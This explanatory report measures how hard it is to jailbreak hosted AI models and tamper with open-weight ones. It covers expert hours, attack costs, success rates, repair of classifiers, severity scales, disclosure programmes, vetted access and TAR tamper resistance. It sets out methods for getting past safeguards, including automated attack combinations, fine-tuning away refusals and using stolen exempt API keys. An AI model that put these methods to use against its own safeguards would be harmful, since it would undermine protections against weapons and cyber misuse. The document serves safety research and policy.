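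Apostol Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the most general claim, that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails. Vassilev adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which, for any fixed procedure that checks proofs, some true statement has no proof that will pass the check. Vassilev treats guardrails as a finite set of rules of the same sort. NIST announced the peer-reviewed paper in June 2026 and said of such a prompt that it is "just a matter of finding it".

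The proof doesn't address how hard it is to find, which matters most. For example, the right password is always somewhere on the list of possible passwords, but the time needed to find it varies enormously. Trying every password of 20 lower-case letters, of which there are about 2 × 10²⁸, would take some 600 billion years at a billion guesses a second. Finding a random one of that length takes a few seconds if the owner has written it on a note stuck to the screen.

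Glukhov and colleagues describe kinds of attack and what each one requires. One requirement is that the model follow complicated instructions without making mistakes, which models in 2023 often couldn't do. The fall in Opus 4's science scores shows that disguises still made a 2025 model perform worse. As models improve, this effect will probably shrink, and attacks of this kind may become more useful unless classifiers improve too.

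Vassilev's result also concerns a fixed set of rules, and a developer can change its rules. The CADE Project's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* therefore concludes that security needs continuous management. A retrained classifier is still a finite set of rules with a gap somewhere, but an attacker whose old method has stopped working has to search for that gap.

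## How much time and money it takes to break hosted safeguards

A complete hosted system combines refusal training with classifiers. Outside testers have measured how much work it takes to find a gap in such a system in expert hours, in dollars and as the share of attempts that succeed. In 2026, a skilled team got past the safeguards of some of the best-defended models within hours, and an automated tool got past those of two other leading models at an average cost of under $300 each.

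### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI's red team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers. In December 2025, AISI published how long it took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests on two systems released six months apart. The older system took ten minutes to break with a publicly known attack, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the better safeguards multiplied the work needed by about 40 but did not make the resulting jailbreak less useful.

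Two systems are too few to establish a trend. Davies, who leads the team, says that breaking the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, a tenfold spread among models of similar age. If the two systems came from different developers, some of the 40-fold difference between them may be due to the developer rather than to when they were built.

Progress was also much more limited outside biology, where one model's safeguards held for about ten minutes instead of five hours. Some classifiers are built for a single subject, and AISI notes that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without disrupting ordinary customers. Coverage can be uneven even within one subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

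AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. Using data from a public attack competition that it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, it compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in classifiers and extra training.

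A criminal with the same skills would probably need longer than this team, which had OpenAI's help when it tested the company's biology safeguards. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. The team's methods have improved along with the defences, according to Davies, so the 40-fold figure may understate how much harder the newer system was to break.

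### Newer results for cyberattacks

AISI had not published an updated comparison by late November 2026, but results for individual models have come out. Its team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the team could not check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May, probably from the same test.

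Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks. It had also used over 700,000 GPU hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one AI chip for about 80 years.

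The increase from ten minutes to six hours may mean that cyber safeguards have improved a lot since 2025. But the ten-minute figure was for a different model and covered harmful topics outside biology in general, and cyber requests may never have been the easiest of these to get past safeguards.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measured how much money it takes to break a hosted model's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. In June and July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

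The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it failed on more than half. A second round with 24 requests worked the same way.

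| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone with similar experience would probably break Grok 4.5 on the first or second try.

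Timm and colleagues got the $58 average by dividing their total spending on random attacks by the 63 that worked. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak still has to test it enough to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates exclude biology, because no random attack was universal for biology on either model. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

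The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate, because testers can't directly measure the cost of finding a working attack until they find one. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, the chance of seeing 1,000 fail in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks work, and that an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 330 attempts on average. Timm and colleagues put the cost of that search at about $14,200. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who searches differently.

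The test's main limitation was that every attack was fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker reads the model's replies and adjusts. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found in a sample and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the graders counted.

In its own cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Sol's clean result in FAR.AI's tests therefore doesn't show that the model itself refuses nearly everything. Either OpenAI's tests are harder than FAR.AI's, or other safeguards blocked attacks that the model would have answered, or both.

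### A newer model that resisted less

The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the random test, however, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests and found a similar result, with the newest model doing worst.

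Another AI model wrote the attacks, so no human expert took part. It either revised its request in response to the target's replies or rephrased the request once to make it more persuasive. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate on cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
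| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among replies, revised requests | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among replies, one persuasive request | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a non-empty reply, the three models did about equally well against revised requests, but Fable 5.1 still did far worse against persuasion. If a classifier caused some of Fable 5's empty replies, though, excluding them leaves out part of the model's protection.

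The overall rates also cover everything from insults to copyright, so the 8.19% is less alarming for someone worried about hazardous capabilities than for someone running a public chatbot. Fable 5.1's worst category was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. That would fit with Anthropic's decision to relax its cyber screening, but the counts were small, at 17 successes and 4. Both Fable models were much more robust than Opus 4.8 on these requests.

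Franco considers it defensible to say that Fable 5.1 is weaker, but is uncertain by how much. He attacked it with a newer model than the one used on the other two, and a better attacker would succeed more often even if the safeguards were no weaker. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an attack as successful. If two are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1, with a success rate of 9.91% against 9.75%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold.

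### Attackers differ more than averages suggest

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will break the safeguards. Among the models added in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

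Attempts aren't independent, partly because people differ so much in skill. Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If everyone had been equally skilled, a person who sent 200 messages would have had about a 0.3% chance of never succeeding. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

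### Why the figures don't form one ranking

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% is for chemical weapons, while Fable 5's 2.72% is an average over ten categories of harm. The tests also used different attackers and judges, so the two numbers don't show that Astra is about twice as robust.

| Tester | Who or what attacks | What counts as a break | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Experts who adapt, sometimes with inside access | A universal jailbreak for one subject | Expert hours |
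| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | Harmful answers to 75% of requests in one subject | Dollars |
| Gray Swan (weapons benchmarks) | Jailbreaks of one or several turns | One successful attempt | Chance per attempt |
| Franco | Another AI model | One answer that four of five AI judges call harmful | Share of requests |

Two of these measures give very different results for GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues also tested it and found no universal jailbreak, including for cyberattacks, while AISI's team developed one in six hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, those six hours would cost $1,200, far less than the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI's method gives for models on which every attack fails. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues tried a fixed list of attacks, while AISI's team kept changing its approach until something worked. The safeguards may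 also have changed between the tests.

FAR.AI's ranking is still useful for comparing the models it covers, since they all faced the same attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a test that the other two passed, and there is no reason to think a more skilled attacker would find them harder to break. Passing is less informative, because a model that passes could take six hours to break or six hundred.

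All four leave out how much harm a break would allow. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark that focuses on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact. That would make breaks easier to compare, though testers would still have to agree on how long the attacker can try and what help they get.

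### From expert hours to calendar days

Even a good estimate of the hours needed doesn't say how many days a safeguard will last, because that also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose a break takes *H* expert hours on average, and *N* people each work on it for *h* hours a day. Together they put in *N* × *h* hours a day, so the mean wait is:

H / (N × h) days

For example, a safeguard 40 times as hard to break as the one that took AISI's experts seven hours has an *H* of 280 hours. If 100 people (*N*) each spend two hours a day (*h*) on it, the mean time until someone breaks it is 280 / 200 = 1.4 days. The chance that someone breaks it within *d* days is 1 − e^(−N·h·d/H), where e is about 2.718.

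| People working two hours a day | Mean wait | Chance of a break within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 days | 5% |
| 10 | 14 days | 39% |
| 100 | 1.4 days | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 hours | Almost certain |

A 40-fold improvement in the safeguard does not make it last longer if 40 times as many people attack it. A popular model might easily attract that many attackers, particularly if the developer restricts something many lawful users want.

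The calculation assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's week-long public test in February 2025 suggests otherwise, because all four successes came in the last two days. If each had been equally likely on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Participants were probably building on what they had learned earlier in the week. When breaking safeguards takes days of such learning, adding more people can't shorten the work to a few hours.

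In other cases the chance of success falls over time. Franco's attacking model could revise a request in up to three steps, and 247 of its 477 initially flagged successes against Fable 5 (52%) came at the first step. If the chance had been small and constant, about a third would have. The easier requests succeeded early, leaving the harder ones for later steps.

The formula also assumes that people work independently and are equally able. The wait is longer if all 100 start with the same public jailbreaks, because they duplicate much of their effort, and shorter if they share what they learn. If only a quarter of them can find a break, as in Gray Swan's contest, the mean wait rises from 1.4 days to 5.6.

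*H* can also change. Work that AISI published in February 2026 suggests that automated search is making breaks easier to find, even in the best-defended systems. But closing attackers' accounts reduces *N* and forces the remaining attackers to work more slowly.

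## Repairing safeguards after a break, and vetting who gets access

Someone who breaks a hosted model's safeguards can use the break only until the developer repairs it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that stops working after three days would give that person little help.

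Anthropic's May 2025 report explains the safeguards its safety policy requires for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Much of the report covers what happens after those safeguards fail.

### Finding the break

A developer can't repair a break it doesn't know about, and an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Classifiers that screen live conversations have to be fast and use little compute, but Anthropic can run slower, more powerful ones over the same conversations afterwards. These can reveal that a jailbreak is in use, although the model has already answered by then.

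Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how broad it is and how good the resulting answers are. If a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, the top payment works out to $520 an hour. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials, and Anthropic says it may raise its payments if jailbreaks are worth more than it offers. The bounty also helps test Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic knows the participants are attacking and can check whether its classifiers detect them.

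A developer that finds a break can close the accounts that used it. This stops those users immediately, at least until they open new accounts. To stop other people who know the method, the developer has to change the safeguard.

### A new classifier in an afternoon

Anthropic's quickest repair starts with one reported jailbreak. A language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on the original and the variations. This is meant to keep the classifier from recognising only one wording of the jailbreak.

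To test the method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming and split them in half by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, then tested it against the later ones. The later attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into the product could take days more.

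This is good evidence that a patch can stop attacks it wasn't trained on. But the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the old classifier and had never encountered the new one. A real attacker would notice that the method had stopped working and try something else. The repair also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more harmless biology in the training data would probably reduce them again.

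Anthropic expected this kind of repair to take one to ten days overall. It conceded that some attacks would get around such repairs entirely and require new defences, which could take weeks or months. The exchange classifier it described in 2026, which reads requests and answers together, was one of these slower repairs.

The company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether that is realistic depends on how often new ones appear. If each repair takes *R* days and the next jailbreak becomes public *G* days after the repair, the share of time when one is available is:

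R / (R + G)

If jailbreaks are to work no more than one day in five, a new one could appear every ten days if each repair takes two days, but only every 50 days if each takes ten. Even one day in five is about six days a month, and a patient attacker could save up questions for those days.

Anthropic argued that the answers people get through a jailbreak would often be poor. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

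The trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems also interrupted the jailbreak group, though its members got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak reduces a model's abilities this much. AISI's later results support the warning, since its universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

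Anthropic also concedes that it has less protection against threats that require only a little help from a model. Rapid repair does little against them, because the attacker may have finished before the developer notices.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic had decided that an earlier model with similar abilities, Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

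Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

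The letter was an export control directive, which governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks.

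Most of what is public about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

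By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and its account now included the exploit code. It had also tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous and had only reached into the classifiers' safety margin.

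If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence of what the same technique might have produced on harder targets. Anthropic says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But outsiders may not be able to read CAISI's own account. The Center for AI Safety says that officials reportedly told CAISI, days before Fable's release, to stop publishing its evaluations.

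Reactions outside the company differed. Willison (2026), the software developer who had earlier questioned Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, called the order "nuts". The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too risky to release publicly. If the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable would be about as risky, and governments intervene when other technologies pose foreseeable dangers of that size.

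That argument depends on the word "easily". Anthropic said that government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new models from leading developers. That is probably right, because narrow jailbreaks are nearly unavoidable. But a government could still reasonably want time to check whether a jailbreak is narrow before letting the model stay online.

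The government first allowed Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, to return on 26 June for a set of US organisations it had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

The 19 days that Fable 5 was offline are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can repair a classifier, because the company was also negotiating with the government. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let them test the repaired safeguards.

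People have publicly claimed more serious breaks of Fable 5, beginning with the disputed one shortly after its launch. These claims remain unconfirmed, and Fable 5 held up in the independent test that FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### Rating a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully eliminated, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first. Anthropic had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the draft within days of Fable's return (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The draft covers only cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

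| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output substantially speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
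| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

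Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have rated highly, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, since every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, Amazon's jailbreak would also have rated 0 if weaker models really could do everything in the report. The rating makes sense as a measure of the extra danger to the public, but it is less useful for judging a safeguard because it depends partly on other companies' products. If a rival released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the rating for a jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to 0 without any change to Fable 5. If several companies released such models at about the same time, each could say that jailbreaking its own product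 added no danger.

Discoverability can change quickly. A jailbreak that one researcher has reported in confidence scores low, but its score rises as soon as somebody posts it online. Developers therefore have to keep rating a jailbreak until they have fixed it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's.

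Jailbreaks are harder to rate than ordinary software flaws. The same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and its effect depends on the product around the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI list among their open questions how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model is in use.

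### Nowhere safe to report

A shared scale helps little if the developer never hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that researchers often have no safe way to report one. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades each report against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after it has fixed them. It is also unclear whether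 someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, though xAI gave researchers an email address for them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers users to report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found no way to describe the jailbreak that produced an answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's retraining test supports this claim.

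Researchers also face legal risk, since testing for harmful answers violates most developers' terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than the weapons bounty. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure after the June withdrawal. The subject may also matter, because developers can fix a software flaw that a cyber jailbreak reveals, while a nerve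 agent recipe remains dangerous once published. That danger justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but not stopping a researcher from saying, months after the repair, that a jailbreak existed.

One proposal is that agreements with researchers should cover only the dangerous details and expire for everything else. The same proposal includes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, alert every affected company and set a deadline for publication. The cybersecurity industry has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though companies are not obliged to respond.

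Some AI companies already share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities under a March 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum (*FMF Information Sharing*). An independent clearinghouse could also publish how long each company takes to repair a jailbreak, which would replace much of the guesswork about how long jailbreaks keep working.

The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI broadly support bounties and public reporting but, according to Infosecurity Magazine, they warn that sorting through submissions can take developers a lot of effort. They recommend that a developer look for weaknesses itself before inviting the public to, and that it make each report easy to track and reproduce.

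### Letting some people through

Repairs make a safeguard harder to break, but they don't help a virologist whose ordinary work it blocks. Vetted access helps such users by removing some restrictions for customers the developer has checked. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was exempting some users from its weapons classifiers if their work required it. Staff manually examined whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

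Vetting gives the developer information that a classifier doesn't have. Anthropic says that when a professional tester and a criminal send the same request, the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it. It therefore planned to block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit them to people it trusted. Partners in Project Glasswing could already use Mythos for defensive work, and by mid-June Anthropic had added about 150 organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

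Vetted access should also reduce the number of people trying to break the safeguards, because it gives lawful users an approved alternative, much as developer mode did on the Xbox One. In the earlier example, 100 people working two hours a day broke a safeguard in 1.4 days on average. If 80 of them stopped trying because vetted access met their needs, the other 20 would take about a week. The delay could be longer if the 80 included most of the skilled professionals. Anthropic argued similarly in 2025 that few people would have a reason to attack classifiers that covered only a narrow range of subjects and allowed exemptions.

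But an exempt account is worth stealing. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer. A thief with an exempt customer's key can avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak, however strong they are. An employee of an approved organisation could also misuse its access, and a criminal might get approved by pretending to represent a real laboratory.

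This risk grows with the number of exempt customers. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing a key in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 20 customers and 87% with 200. If a developer approves only a few large organisations, fewer keys can be lost, but more students, independent researchers and small companies have a reason to look for a jailbreak.

Anthropic requires exempt customers to meet security standards, monitors how they use the model and has contractors look for leaked keys. It considered misuse of an exemption unlikely overall. Unlike the leaked master key for HDCP, a stolen key is easy to cancel because the developer can block it centrally. Noticing the theft is harder, because a sudden burst of questions about dangerous viruses would look suspicious from a novelist's account but not from a virology laboratory that sends such questions every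 day.

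## Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can revoke that copy the way a developer can cancel a stolen API key. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the loss of monitoring, repair and control over access as permanent. A company that hosts an open-weight model for users can add a classifier, but an attacker can choose another company or run the model privately.

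For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Until the weights were released, Moonshot could have tightened K3's safeguards for every user at once. The news site Forkast reports that the weights were then posted online as a download of about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Running the model requires much more expensive hardware, which people can rent.

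### What it costs to remove refusals

A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove most of an open-weight model's refusals. In an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, a red-teamer cut the refusal rate from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The model kept its main capabilities, according to the newsletter summary *Kimi K2.5*.

The ten hours needed to alter an open-weight model is at least as long as AISI's experts took to find universal jailbreaks for some well-defended hosted models. The bigger difference is that the altered model keeps working indefinitely and needs no special prompting. If one person spends $500 to alter a model and posts it, and 1,000 people use it, the cost is 50 cents per user.

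Many open-weight models share this weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more willing, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one such attack.

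The limit on lost knowledge matters because tampering can make a model comply with harmful requests but also make it much less capable. Without that limit, tampering cut one model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The grader still judged its answers harmful, but they would probably have been less useful to a criminal.

Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion weights. In early tests, two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so some users will weaken refusals without meaning to.

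### Training a model to resist retraining

Five of the 21 models had extra defences, some designed for this problem. Tamper resistance means training a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model's general abilities. The developer gets one chance to do this and can't respond to what attackers do next.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its main version starts with unlearning, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from the finished model. TAR then makes a temporary copy of the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text to simulate an attack, and measures how well the attack worked. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this process hundreds of times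 with different simulated attacks.

The training looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ · average of T(attack(θ)) + R(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and T is low if the attacked model still spreads its predictions across many possible next words in hazardous text. R measures how much worse the model has become at handling harmless text, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to usefulness. Without R, the easiest solution would be to set the weights to random numbers, which would resist every attack but make the model useless.

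The choice of T made a large difference. An earlier approach trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction errors. The model learned to cause huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty rather than error blocked the simulated attacks throughout.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a small Llama 3 model with multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that could contribute to weapons or cyberattacks. A model that guessed at random would score 25%. They used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which TAR's training had not included.

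| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best rival method after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

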